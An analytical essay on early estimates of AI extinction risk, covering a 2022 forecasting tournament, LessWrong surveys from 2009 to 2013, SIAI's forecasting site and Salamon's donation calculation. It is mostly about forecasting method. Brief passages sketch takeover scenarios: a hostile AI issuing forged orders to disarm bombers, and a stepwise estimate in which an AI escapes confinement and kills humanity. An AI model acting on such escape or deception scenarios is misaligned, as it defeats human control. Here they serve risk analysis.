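Yudkowsky said he was impressed by Caplan's perfect betting record. One of Caplan's readers objected that he could win $1,000 by betting ten pessimistic economists $100 each that the dollar wouldn't suffer hyperinflation by 2030, and that this would be no great achievement. Records on harder questions might be better evidence of skill. If the people who forecast ordinary events best also agreed about extinction, we would have some reason to trust them on it.

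The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, partly to test this. Of the 169 participants, some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or the climate. The others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions that settle within a year or so. Participants answered questions about both the near future and the risk of human extinction.

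According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted people to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants first worked alone, then in teams with the same type of forecaster, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about that year, so they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say, which is similar to Fox's idea of betting on later bets. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it rewards agreement with other forecasters rather than accuracy.

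Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

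The correlations between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Forecasting skill might still help people estimate extinction risk, since the participants were so similar in accuracy that 38 questions may not have been enough to separate the good forecasters from the very good. But these results don't show that superforecasters' low estimates deserve more trust.

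On AI progress the two groups did differ. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI scores on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
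| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so it makes more sense to count them as roughly one surprise. Using the average probabilities, the ratio is then about 2.5 to 1. That is modest evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better, but it doesn't establish that their 3% is also closer to the truth.

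The experts may have done better on AI only because they expected all technology to move quickly. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Knowing how soon AI will become powerful also isn't enough to judge whether it will then kill everyone.

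The institute also tested two simple formulas, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The formulas did well because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The no-change formula would also predict each year that humanity won't go extinct, and it would be right until the year extinction happened. Its good record is therefore no evidence that the risk is low, and much the same is true of the record of a human forecaster who scores well by expecting little to change.

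More questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The answer will be better evidence of how fast AI is advancing than of the chance of extinction.

Waiting until 2100 wouldn't help much either. The median expert gave a 97% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by then, and the median superforecaster gave 99.6%. If it hasn't, the likelihood ratio favoring the superforecasters will be only 1.03. Someone who thought in 2022 that the two groups were equally likely to be right should then give the superforecasters a 50.7% chance of being right.

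## What probabilities of catastrophe were stated on LessWrong from 2009 to 2013?

LessWrong ran four surveys in these years. In each, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that some catastrophe would kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. None of the surveys asked how likely AI was to cause such a catastrophe. From 2011 on, the published results also show which disaster respondents thought most likely to kill that many people. About one in seven chose unfriendly AI, the community's term for a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare. Stated probabilities of an AI catastrophe are much harder to find, and some members complained at the time that SIAI wasn't explaining its own estimates.

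### The first survey

Scott Alexander ran the first LessWrong survey in 2009, and 166 people answered it. In *survey results*, posted that May, he reported the probabilities they gave to many claims, including that God exists, that we live in a computer simulation and that doctors will one day revive people frozen today. One question asked for the probability "that we make it to 2100 without a catastrophe killing >90% of us". The mean answer was 73.1%, which implies a 26.9% chance of catastrophe, and the median was 80%, which implies a 20% chance. Respondents disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 24.6 percentage points.

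Unlike the question people now ask about p(doom), this one covers every cause, from asteroids to war. It also uses a different criterion from Ord's or Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. Nearly seven billion people were alive in 2009, so a disaster that killed 90% would have left almost 700 million, who might have rebuilt everything. A reader of a later survey pointed out that humanity could lose 95% of its people and still colonise the galaxy, while a disaster that killed only 5% could end any chance of leaving Earth.

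The survey also asked for the year of the Singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than people would transform the world, and the median answer was 2067. Of the 114 people with an opinion about what it would look like, 85 preferred Yudkowsky's version, in which a single AI improves itself very quickly, and 29 preferred Hanson's, in which change is more gradual and spread across the economy. Many respondents therefore probably had AI in mind when they thought about the years up to 2100, but their answers don't show how much of the 20% they attributed to it.

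Respondents also seem to have named the risk they considered most severe, although Alexander didn't publish a count. One reader was puzzled that a respondent had picked an asteroid strike yet gave humanity only a 70% chance of surviving. If asteroids were the most likely of eight dangers that added up to 30%, they would account for at least 3.75 percentage points. Impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happen roughly once every 100 million years, which is about a one-in-a-million chance per century. But the respondent may have taken "most severe" to mean the worst disaster if it happened, rather than the most likely one.

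Another reader, more troubled by the confident answers, said his main takeaway from the survey was that many members "still think they can assign 99%+ probabilities based on no good info". He thought the questions about aliens and existential risk were the worst examples, and suggested that LessWrong go back to basics. One member defended a high probability for life elsewhere by pointing to the size of the universe. When someone suggested that the confident respondents might believe they had good information, the reply was that they had none, so they must have made a mistake in their reasoning.

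The complaint seems fairer about aliens than about catastrophe. No event in about 50 centuries of recorded history has killed 90% of humanity, so a person who trusted that record could reasonably put the risk in the next century at 1 or 2%, and so be about 99% sure that humanity will avoid such a disaster. No similar record would support being 99% sure that it will happen. The weak point in the low estimate is its assumption that the next century will resemble earlier ones, which people who worry about new technology deny.

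### The Uncertain Future

SIAI had a more elaborate forecasting tool, a website called The Uncertain Future. Visitors gave probabilities for separate developments, and the site combined them into a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive.

One of its questions asked for the probability that a disaster not involving nuclear weapons would "set progress toward human-level AI back decades or centuries". The examples were runaway climate change, an engineered plague, self-copying nanomachines, economic collapse, a world government that restricted technology, and "something unknown". AI wasn't listed as a possible cause.

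The site let people express uncertainty about their own probabilities. For both 2010 and 2070, the model took a low, a middle and a high value for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of what the person thought the probability might be. Visitors who did not know where to start could read short claims from published authors. Some claims had a button next to them that loaded SIAI's interpretation of that author's view.

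The site stored the values as base-10 logarithms. Rees's middle value was −2.3010, or 0.5%. This appears to be a chance per year, since 0.5% multiplied by 100 years gives the 50% Rees was known for. The last column below is calculated by applying each middle value to every year from 2010 to 2070.

| Author | Middle value per year | Low and high values | Chance of at least one such disaster in 60 years |
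|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Rees | 0.5% | 0.17% and 1.5% | 26% |
| Nick Bostrom | 0.2% | 0.01% and 3.9% | 11% |
| Chris Nelson, who listed failed predictions of the apocalypse | 0.002% | 0.0001% and 0.004% | 0.1% |

A fourth author, Richard Heinberg, expected technology to stop advancing once oil production peaked. The site's figure for him was 2% a year in 2010, falling to 0.5% by 2070.

Some of these interpretations were poor. The site made the common mistake of treating Rees's figure as a probability of human extinction. A yearly risk of 0.5% also adds up to only 39% over a century, because each year's risk applies only if the disaster hasn't already happened. Reaching 50% would take a yearly risk of about 0.69%. Bostrom gave no date for his minimum of 25%, so SIAI had to supply the time span. The claim next to his button was only that people may underestimate such disasters because nobody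 survives to learn from one.

The site did not give Leslie a button. Instead, it used the Doomsday Argument to derive a 0.4% to 0.8% chance of a catastrophe by 2070. Leslie's own estimate was at least 30% over five centuries, which at a constant rate would be at least about 4% over 60 years.

Splitting a forecast into parts made its assumptions visible, and anyone could replace Rees's numbers with Nelson's and see what changed. But a visitor who clicked a button could easily mistake SIAI's guess about what an expert would have said for the expert's own estimate.

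### The Irrationality Game

In 2010 LessWrong members played the Irrationality Game, which reversed the site's usual voting, where members voted up comments they liked. Players posted beliefs they considered more likely to be true than other members did, each with a rough probability or a phrase such as "fairly confident". Readers voted a comment *up* if they disagreed and *down* if they agreed, so a high score meant that the community considered the belief irrational.

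A reader could disagree with a player over the number alone. Under the rules, a reader who was 90% sure of a claim should vote against a player who was 99.9% sure of it, while a reader at 99.5% could vote either way. Players were also supposed to consider other people's disagreement before choosing their number. The game attracted more than 900 comments.

The early leader was a claim, at 95%, that flying saucers are real and under the control of unknown entities. It had 64 points when one reader remarked that it was the highest-scoring comment he could remember. This caused some embarrassment, because LessWrong's list of top comments didn't account for the game's rules, so newcomers saw the claim ranked as the best comment on the site. When someone asked the player what probability he would have given before he looked into the subject, he said less than 0.01%. To go from there to 95%, he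 needed evidence at least 190,000 times more probable if the saucers were real than if they weren't.

One entry was about AI. A player gave 75% to the idea that Google was deliberately taking over the internet to make sure the Singularity happened under its control and was friendly. When pressed, the player admitted exaggerating and lowered the estimate to 55–60%. The player said the evidence about Google's motives seemed evenly balanced, but it was more comfortable to believe that the company was doing something good with its power. Another member, who knew at least three people who had worked at Google, put a weaker version of the claim at up to 30% and the original at less than 5%.

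Someone else replied that Google was the most likely source of *unfriendly* AI anywhere, and that as far as he knew it had done no research on making AI friendly. In this exchange, the players argued about percentages for Google's secret intentions but gave none for the danger that made those intentions matter.

The scores don't measure how likely LessWrong users thought any of these things were. Readers were told to vote up a belief whether they found it overconfident or underconfident, so even a very high score doesn't show which way they disagreed. Players were also asked to post only beliefs that set them apart from the rest of the site. The game is better evidence of how users discussed strange beliefs. Players were expected to give a percentage for each belief, other people replied with their own percentages, and at least one player lowered his number when questioned.

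### Should SIAI have published its numbers?

In late 2010 Alexander Kruel, a German member who posted as XiXiDu, asked SIAI, or anyone who shared its views, to set out "concisely and mathematically" how it had concluded that friendly AI should come first. He wanted stated probabilities, like those the players of the game gave, and the reasoning that led to those numbers rather than others.

Kruel was following the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had recently criticised what he called SIAI's "Scary Idea", that anyone who built advanced AI would very likely end the human race unless the AI was provably safe. Goertzel had objected that showing that something frightening is possible is very different from showing that it is likely.

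Kruel listed the uncertainties that he thought a proper estimate should cover:

- whether AI would develop gradually or improve itself explosively
- whether an AI that wasn't friendly would be hostile, or would simply lack any will of its own
- whether intelligence alone would make an AI dangerous without something like advanced nanotechnology
- whether anyone could prove an AI safe at all
- what harm might follow from slowing down research
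- why most AI scientists disagreed with SIAI, as did people who knew its arguments well, among whom he counted Hanson and Bostrom.

As examples of what he wanted, Kruel gave Hanson's estimate of the chance that we live in a simulation and Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's analysis of how much it is worth spending to deflect asteroids. Carlsmith's six-step estimate from 2021 is close to what Kruel asked for, because a reader who rejects one step can change its probability and recalculate.

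Kruel also gave his own argument against a high probability of catastrophe. If civilisations often built AIs that escaped their control and spread through space, he said, we might expect to see some trace of them, and we see none. This is weak evidence, because the sky would look just as empty if civilisations were extremely rare. A friendly AI might also spread through space, so the lack of traces doesn't count against unfriendly AI in particular.

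*Other Existential Risks*, a LessWrong post that questioned the focus on AI, made the narrower complaint that neither Yudkowsky nor anybody else at SIAI had explained in detail why we should expect runaway superhuman intelligence so soon. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had challenged Yudkowsky about this in a recorded conversation, and the post called Yudkowsky's answers "throwaway remarks". Tim Tyler had pointed the post's author to his own estimate of when AI would arrive, but it relied on a survey whose participants were probably self-selected. Tyler had raised the same objection to other people's estimates of p(doom).

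At least one person who worked at SIAI, Michael Anissimov, defended giving numerical probabilities. Kruel quoted him as telling people to "stop taking the numbers so damn seriously", but another member supplied the rest of the passage, in which Anissimov objected only to taking the impression of precision seriously. He said that listeners have to convert a phrase such as "pretty likely" into a probability anyway, and that one can record a number, check it and update it. Anissimov had worked on The Uncertain Future, where he most appreciated meeting experts who were willing to make such estimates. He urged futurists to take the risk of making them too.

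Kruel would presumably have replied that a number without reasons is of little use to outsiders. He didn't object to people stating probabilities and updating them, but he didn't think those probabilities should persuade anyone else to act until someone showed where they came from. That seems right if the aim is to persuade strangers to give money, though the standard is harder to meet than it looks. SIAI could have published a figure for each of Kruel's uncertainties, but it had no measurements to base them on. By Yudkowsky's own rule that numbers should come from numbers, a table of guesses would have misled readers about how much SIAI knew.

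In 2011 Kruel began to email the question to AI researchers and post their answers on LessWrong. He asked them for the probability of human extinction *given* badly done AI, by which he meant an AI that could modify itself and that nobody had shown to be safe. This conditional probability is much closer to the modern question about p(doom) than anything in the surveys.

Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before, was one of the first to answer Kruel. Legg thought that humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would probably play a part, but he said there was a big difference between extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years. He put the probability of extinction within a year at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. That range could justify anything from being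 careful to stopping the research.

### The 2011 survey

LessWrong had grown a great deal by its second survey, which 1,090 people took. Only 519 of them could be shown to post on the site, so the respondents are more safely described as readers than members. As in the first survey, they estimated the probability of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity. *2011 Survey Results* (2011) reports a mean of 67.6% and a median of 80%. A quarter of respondents gave 50% or less, and another quarter gave 90% or more.

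In a separate question, respondents chose the disaster they thought most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. A bioengineered pandemic came first with 194 votes, and unfriendly AI second with 180, or 16.5% of respondents.

The 16.5% is the share of respondents who picked AI as the most likely disaster, not a probability of catastrophe. A respondent might put the total risk at 20% and pick AI from the list of eight disasters. If the list is complete and the disasters don't overlap, AI must account for more than an eighth of the total, so her probability for it is between 2.5% and 20%. A second respondent with the same total who picks a pandemic could give AI anything from zero to just under 10%, which could be higher than the first respondent's estimate. The Oxford survey of 2008 was more informative on this point because Sandberg and Bostrom asked for a separate probability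 of extinction by superintelligent AI. The median answer was 5%.

The write-up called AI the second "most feared" risk, which led to an argument. One reader thought the result looked bad for SIAI, noting that 38.5% of respondents had read at least three quarters of Yudkowsky's main essays, the Sequences, but only 16.5% chose AI. He asked whether the danger was too hard to understand, SIAI had explained it badly, or the crowd was right. Someone replied that if 83.5% had chosen AI, people would have called it groupthink.

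Others pointed out that the question had asked what was most likely, not most worrying. One said a person could think AI half as probable as nuclear war but a thousand times worse. Another said he would never choose AI if he doubted that anyone would build it before 2100. Several thought a nuclear war or an engineered plague might come first because it required fewer breakthroughs.

One member described a case in which AI matters most even though it kills nobody. In this case, other dangers will destroy us in 2100 unless a friendly AI prevents it, an unfriendly AI would kill us if it came first, and the two are about equally hard to build. If nobody builds either, the other dangers will kill us, and only a friendly AI could have saved us. Someone who believed this could fully support SIAI's work and still choose pandemics in the survey, so the survey can't measure how many readers agreed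 with SIAI about what to work on.

Respondents with stronger ties to LessWrong gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe. They were also more likely to choose unfriendly AI as the most probable cause, and they expected the Singularity sooner. One member found these patterns among the 822 respondents who had answered at least one probability question in percentages, measuring their ties with a single score that combined karma, reading of the Sequences and time in the community. The chance of seeing each pattern by accident was below 1%.

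Reading Yudkowsky may have convinced people that AI was dangerous, or people who already thought so may have read more and stayed longer. Both explanations fit this pattern equally well. The analysis doesn't include the size of the differences, and it can't show whether the committed readers were better informed or had merely absorbed the local opinion.

The data also had technical problems. Some people wrote ".01", and Alexander couldn't tell whether they meant 1% or 0.01%. His spreadsheet also rounded everything to two decimal places, which erased the smallest probabilities. One respondent hesitated over the question about reviving frozen people, because his answer would be "incredibly low" only because he expected humanity to die out. He didn't give a probability of survival.

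### The 2012 and 2013 surveys

The next two surveys had 1,195 and 1,636 respondents, and the answers about catastrophe hardly changed. The table shows the chances of survival as chances of catastrophe.

| Survey | Respondents | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Median | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 26.9% | 20% | Not reported |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 32.4% | 20% | 10% to 50% |
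| 2012 | 1,195 | 28.9% | 20% | 10% to 45% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 27.1% | 20% | 5% to 40% |

The four medians of exactly 20% may reflect a preference for round numbers as much as a stable judgment of the risk. Someone who thinks that humanity will probably be fine, but isn't sure, is more likely to write 80% than 77% or 83%. The true middle of opinion could therefore have moved by several points without changing the median. The respondents also changed between surveys. In 2012, 47% said that they hadn't taken an earlier one.

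The mean is higher than the median in every year because a minority gave very high chances of catastrophe. A reader of the 2013 results noticed that the mean also barely distinguishes small probabilities from tiny ones, and suggested averaging on the log-odds scale instead. Suppose three people put the risk at 20%, 20% and 0.0001%. The median is 20% and the mean is 13%. Changing the third answer to 0.1% would leave the median the same and barely affect the mean. The average on the log-odds scale is 0.4%, because one extremely confident person outweighs the other two. Neither way of averaging is obviously right, but the choice can change the answer by a factor of 30.

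Answers to the question about the most likely disaster were also similar from year to year. The figures are shares of all respondents whose answers were published, including those who skipped the question.

| Most likely to kill over 90% of humanity by 2100 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioengineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23.0% | 22.8% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% | 12.8% |
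| Environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% | 10.7% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Asteroid | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.9% |

(For environmental collapse, *2011 Survey Results* prints 12.3%, but 145 votes out of 1,090 is 13.3%.)

AI fell to third place in 2012 and stayed there. The two kinds of pandemic together received about twice as many votes as any other danger, and one reader wondered whether LessWrong was focusing its discussions on the wrong risk. The results suggest that not everyone in the community was preoccupied with AI.

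A reader of the 2013 results asked why anybody chose AI over nanotechnology or engineered diseases. He argued that people with bad intentions could use simpler AI tools to develop those other weapons long before a machine could outthink humanity. Someone replied that if a self-copying machine escaped by accident, it would run out of the particular fuel it was designed for, and bombers could burn what was left because a radio warning travels faster than the machines do. A hostile AI, the person added, would have foreseen the bombers and sent forged orders to take them apart for maintenance. This explains why AI might be harder to stop than a nanotechnology accident, but it doesn't address people who deliberately use AI tools to make a weapon, and neither person gave a probability.

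In both the 2012 and 2013 surveys, about 92% of respondents gave a probability of catastrophe, although they could leave the question blank. Around half of them had never posted a comment. By then, it was ordinary for LessWrong readers, when asked, to put a number on the chance that most of humanity would be wiped out. Their estimates may not have been reliable, since respondents were overconfident on a factual question included in both surveys.

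### Risk or survival?

Anyone using these surveys has to check whether a number is the chance of catastrophe or the chance of avoiding one. In 2011 a respondent warned that people in a hurry would get the question wrong, because it asked for the chance of *avoiding* a catastrophe but the answer box was labelled "p(xrisk)". If one person in 20 meant a 20% risk but typed 20 instead of 80, the mean chance of catastrophe would be three points too high, though the median would barely change.

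The published results for 2013 have the same defect. They list "P(Global catastrophic risk)" with a mean of 72.9% and a median of 80%. These figures almost certainly show the chance of survival, not catastrophe, because they closely match those for 2012, which are labeled "No catastrophic risk".

The mistake seems to have affected the analysis as well. According to the 2013 results, people who believed in life extension and in the simulation hypothesis were, "weirdly", slightly less likely to believe in catastrophic risk. If the column contained chances of survival, the finding should be reversed, and these people thought catastrophe slightly more likely. That would agree with the 2012 analysis, in which such beliefs went together with belief in catastrophic risk.

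Something similar may have happened earlier. In 2009 Alexander reported that people who thought aliens probable were more confident of reaching 2100. He suggested that they had read about the Great Filter, the idea that some obstacle stops nearly all life from spreading through space. If there are no aliens, something may have killed them, and it may kill us too. In 2011 he wrote that people who believed in aliens saw a higher risk, and that he had found the same thing last time. Misreading a column of survival chances as risks would explain the contradiction.

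## What were the early numbers meant to communicate?

The surveys show which probabilities LessWrong readers gave when asked, but not why anyone would volunteer one. People who volunteered probabilities around 2010 were often trying to decide which danger deserved money and effort. Most of them cared less about the exact figure than about its implications.

### A threshold for choosing a cause

In April 2011 the mathematical physicist John Baez discussed on his blog, Azimuth, what he should work on. *What To Do*, a LessWrong post about the discussion, presented the choice as one between environmentalism and friendly AI. Yudkowsky argued with the Australian science fiction writer Greg Egan in the comments on Azimuth. One LessWrong reader thought Egan's scepticism, which he had also expressed in 2008, rested on an assumption that people would always have software tools good enough to keep up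 with any AI. Baez agreed with Egan that multiplying a very large benefit by a very small probability is "a highly unstable way to make decisions".

Yudkowsky answered that he thought the odds of badly done AI wiping us out were "easily larger than 10%", which he didn't consider small. He said that if someone could show by a qualitative argument that the probability was under about 1%, AI would probably be the wrong use of extra resources, and "we'll drop the AI business" until people had dealt with everything more realistic. In that case, he thought the resources should go to other neglected dangers, such as nanotechnology, rather than to global warming.

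So Yudkowsky's number was mainly a way of ranking causes. He said in the same discussion that he was reluctant to give exact probabilities on such topics, and compared doing so to the sin of writing too many significant digits. "Easily larger than 10%" is only a lower bound, but it is far enough above 1% to settle the question he cared about, and the answer would be the same whether the risk was 15% or 40%. He didn't say what people should do if they put the risk between 1% and 10%.

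A threshold of this kind also depends on the alternatives. Suppose AI carries a 2% risk and a million dollars would remove a thousandth of it, while nanotechnology carries a 1% risk and the same money would remove a hundredth. The money would do five times as much good if spent on nanotechnology, although AI is the larger danger. *Other Existential Risks* had asked SIAI for a quantitative comparison like this in 2010. It also questioned whether neglect is a good reason to choose a cause, since people may be ignoring a problem because they can't do anything about it. Carl Shulman, who worked on existential risk, gave a different explanation for the neglect in the comments. Governments prepare for plagues and nuclear war because smaller versions of these disasters would also kill many people, and the extinction risk gets attention as a by-product. He saw only the beginnings of something similar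 for AI, in the interest in machine ethics that military drones had prompted.

On LessWrong, one reader greeted Yudkowsky's comment with "Finally, some quantification!" and listed four things it could mean, which he thought ran from strongest to weakest:

1. The risk is easily larger than 10%.
2. The risk is at least 10%.
3. Nobody has a compelling qualitative argument that it is below 1%.
4. Somebody has a compelling argument that it is at least 1%.

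He asked for calculations to support the fourth claim, but there is a weaker one. A person who knows nothing about AI can say that she hasn't seen a good argument for a risk below 1%, whereas to defend the fourth claim she would need an argument of her own. Yudkowsky had said that he didn't want to play "burden-of-proof tennis". Yet in offering to drop the subject, he did ask the sceptics to argue first.

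The same reader wanted to know when an intelligence explosion would happen. Yudkowsky had told Baez that he had no way of knowing and was reluctant to make up an answer. Someone called this hypocritical, given his old essay against saying "I don't know". Another member defended him, recalling that he split his planning about equally between futures in which the Singularity came before roughly 2040 and futures in which it came later, which is a probability distribution, though a wide one. Yudkowsky had also been more forthcoming in his recorded conversation with Scott Aaronson, where he expected superintelligence in "one to ten decades", probably towards the lower end.

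The expected date of human-level AI matters when choosing which cause to support. *Other Existential Risks* pointed out that if such AI is far enough off, we will have to survive the other dangers without its help. Shulman thought there were good reasons to assign a large share of the probability to dates before 2100. By then people would have had one and a half times as long as the history of AI so far to work on it, with much cheaper computers and better brain imaging.

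Another reader offered to bet against Yudkowsky's claim at odds of 1000 to 1, and somebody replied with a smiley. The fair odds for a 10% risk are only 9 to 1, so the offer looks generous, but Yudkowsky could never have collected because he would have won only if the catastrophe happened.

One reader did attempt a calculation. His estimate assumed that humanity survives long enough to build advanced AI, and had five steps:

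- people write a self-modifying program with at least human-level intelligence
- it improves itself until nobody can predict its actions in detail
- it can escape from any confinement
- it can then wipe out humanity if it "wants" to
- a computer that someone tells to kill people will try to do it.

He gave each step "a high number" without saying which, and found it hard to imagine anyone rationally getting a total below 12%. The table shows what the total would be if every step had the same probability, given the steps before it.

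| Probability of each step | All five steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 66% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

People might call both 50% and 80% "likely", but raising each step from 50% to 80% makes the total ten times larger. The reader also put the chance that we destroy ourselves first below 11/12. At exactly 11/12, the overall risk would be 12% × 1/12, or 1%, which is Yudkowsky's threshold. So the reader was probably working out how likely the other dangers would have to be before AI dropped off the list.

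The last step is the weak one, because it concerns an AI that someone has ordered to kill people. SIAI was more worried about an AI that kills people because its makers gave it the wrong goals, and the estimate has no step for how likely that is. Adding a step with a 50% probability would cut the 12% to 6% and the overall risk to 0.5%.

Not everyone on LessWrong shared Yudkowsky's threshold. In 2010 a member who had dismissed the danger from AI "did the math". He gave a 30% chance that at least one of the first couple of dozen advanced AIs would improve itself suddenly, a 10% chance that this would happen without adequate safeguards, and a 10% chance that such an AI would then go rogue. The combined probability is 0.3%. Yudkowsky would have told someone with that estimate to work on other things, but the member called it "completely unacceptable". With seven billion people alive, it amounted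 to 21 million expected deaths.

### Salamon's estimate of what a donation buys

Anna Salamon, a SIAI researcher, used a probability of catastrophe to calculate an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. She presented the calculation at the Singularity Summit, a conference in New York on 3 and 4 October 2009. Orban (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, counted over 800 people in the audience. Salamon gave the last talk of the conference, and its title included the phrase "a back of the envelope calculation".

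Salamon began by complaining that people act out roles instead of working out how to reach their goals. For example, they spend years in medical school because being a doctor seems important, without doing basic research on what other careers pay. She wanted people to write their estimates down. According to The New Atlantis (2009), she then put the risk from AI at 7% and the number of lives affected at about seven billion. The reporter, who was unimpressed, guessed the 7% meant the chance of the world ending.

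Salamon concluded that half a day of work would save about 800 lives, as would $100 of funding. The New Atlantis left out the steps in between, but readers can roughly infer what they implied from her inputs and result.

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from AI | 7% | Salamon |
| People affected | 7 billion | Salamon |
| Expected deaths | 490 million | 7% × 7 billion |
| Lives saved per $100 | 800 | Salamon |
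| Share of the risk that $100 removes | 1 in 612,500 | 800 / 490 million |
| Cost of removing the whole risk at that rate | About $61 million | 612,500 × $100 |

If she counted only people alive at the time, her figures imply that $61 million would have been enough to make AI safe, provided every dollar did as much good as the first. Few people would consider that a cautious estimate of what money can achieve. The 7% affects the result much less than this estimate does, because halving the risk only halves the number of lives saved, whereas the estimated effect of $100 on the risk could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

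Salamon told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and estimates. She advised them to recalculate more carefully if the stakes seemed high. But she also said that she had discussed the estimate with many people and that "the bargain seems robust". She thought that if AI developed gradually, the result might be ten times lower and still be extraordinarily good value.

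When the Singularity Institute (2011) announced that donors would match up to $125,000 in gifts, commenters on LessWrong brought up the figure of eight lives saved per dollar. At that rate, the full $250,000 in gifts and matching funds would have saved two million people. One reader thought a rough calculation with such a result was probably wrong. Another, Peter Wildeford, called it "an awful, awful lot" and said that if it was true, he would give his money to SIAI.

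In 2013 Kruel published Salamon's figure on his own site as a claim about donations to SIAI, by then renamed MIRI. Some LessWrong members called this a misquotation, because he had left out her warnings and because, in their view, she had estimated the value of making AI turn out well by any route, not only through one institute. Others pointed out that her slide had included the words "per $100 of funding". A harsher critic said she had made up numbers and multiplied them to get a self-serving result. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, defended the warnings but said the estimate was nowhere near as robust as she had claimed. Salamon agreed with him, saying that the issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009 and that she now thought the benefit of donating was lower, though still high.

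Alexander later gave a test for such calculations in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). His example was an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, of how many years of healthy life a doctor saves. He said the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, twenty or even fifty without affecting the argument that medicine isn't an especially good way to help people. Salamon's result seems to pass this test. The charity evaluator GiveWell had once estimated that it cost $1,600 to save a life by giving out mosquito nets. Eight lives per dollar is 12,800 times better, so her figure could be several thousand times too high and SIAI would still save more lives per dollar.

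But this only allows for errors in the size of the effect, not its direction. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that work on existential risk can also make things worse, and that well-meaning people tend to underestimate this possibility. If a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is only a fifth of what someone would calculate by assuming it will lower the risk. If the odds are reversed, donating does harm in expectation, and the expected harm grows with the stakes.

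Other members made similar calculations. One compared two possible worlds in which different kinds of research would help, and arrived at similar figures for them, 1.4% and 1.8%. He noticed that he still couldn't decide what to do, because the right action in one world would be the wrong one in the other. Another answered Kruel's demand for numbers by assuming a 1% chance of extinction by AI within a century, which he considered low, and that $10 million a year would cut that risk by a tenth. He concluded that $1 billion would save a million lives, at $1,000 each. His assumptions actually imply about seven million lives, at around $140 each.

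Kruel replied that he couldn't pull a 1% "out of my hat" and make himself believe it. The commenter agreed that nobody else could supply Kruel's probability for him. He said it was fine to make up a number in this case, but Kruel should base it on what he actually believed. He added that if Kruel ignored the danger, he would also be assuming a number, zero. Kruel welcomed this as the kind of explanation he had been missing. The 1% was therefore an example for Kruel to replace with his own figure, not the commenter's p(doom).

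Salamon gave no probability when she argued that AI was dangerous. In her opening talk at the Summit, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill us, because almost any goal is easier to reach by taking apart what is already here, including people. She based this on general reasoning about intelligence and goals, and deliberately avoided relying on forecasts of computing power. She gave the 7% only when comparing ways to spend time and money. For her, at least, the number seems to have been meant more to inform a decision than to convince anyone of the danger.

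### Pascal's mugging

The objection from Egan and Baez resembles Pascal's mugging, the problem that later led Alexander to recommend made-up numbers only as a second opinion. Yudkowsky named the problem in October 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue two years later. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money the next day. Pascal refuses because he doubts that the mugger will return. The mugger answers that if there is even one chance in 1,000 that he will keep his word, Pascal should accept a promise of 2,000 times the money.

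If p is the probability that the mugger pays and R is the reward as a multiple of what is in the wallet, Pascal expects to gain whenever

p × R > 1

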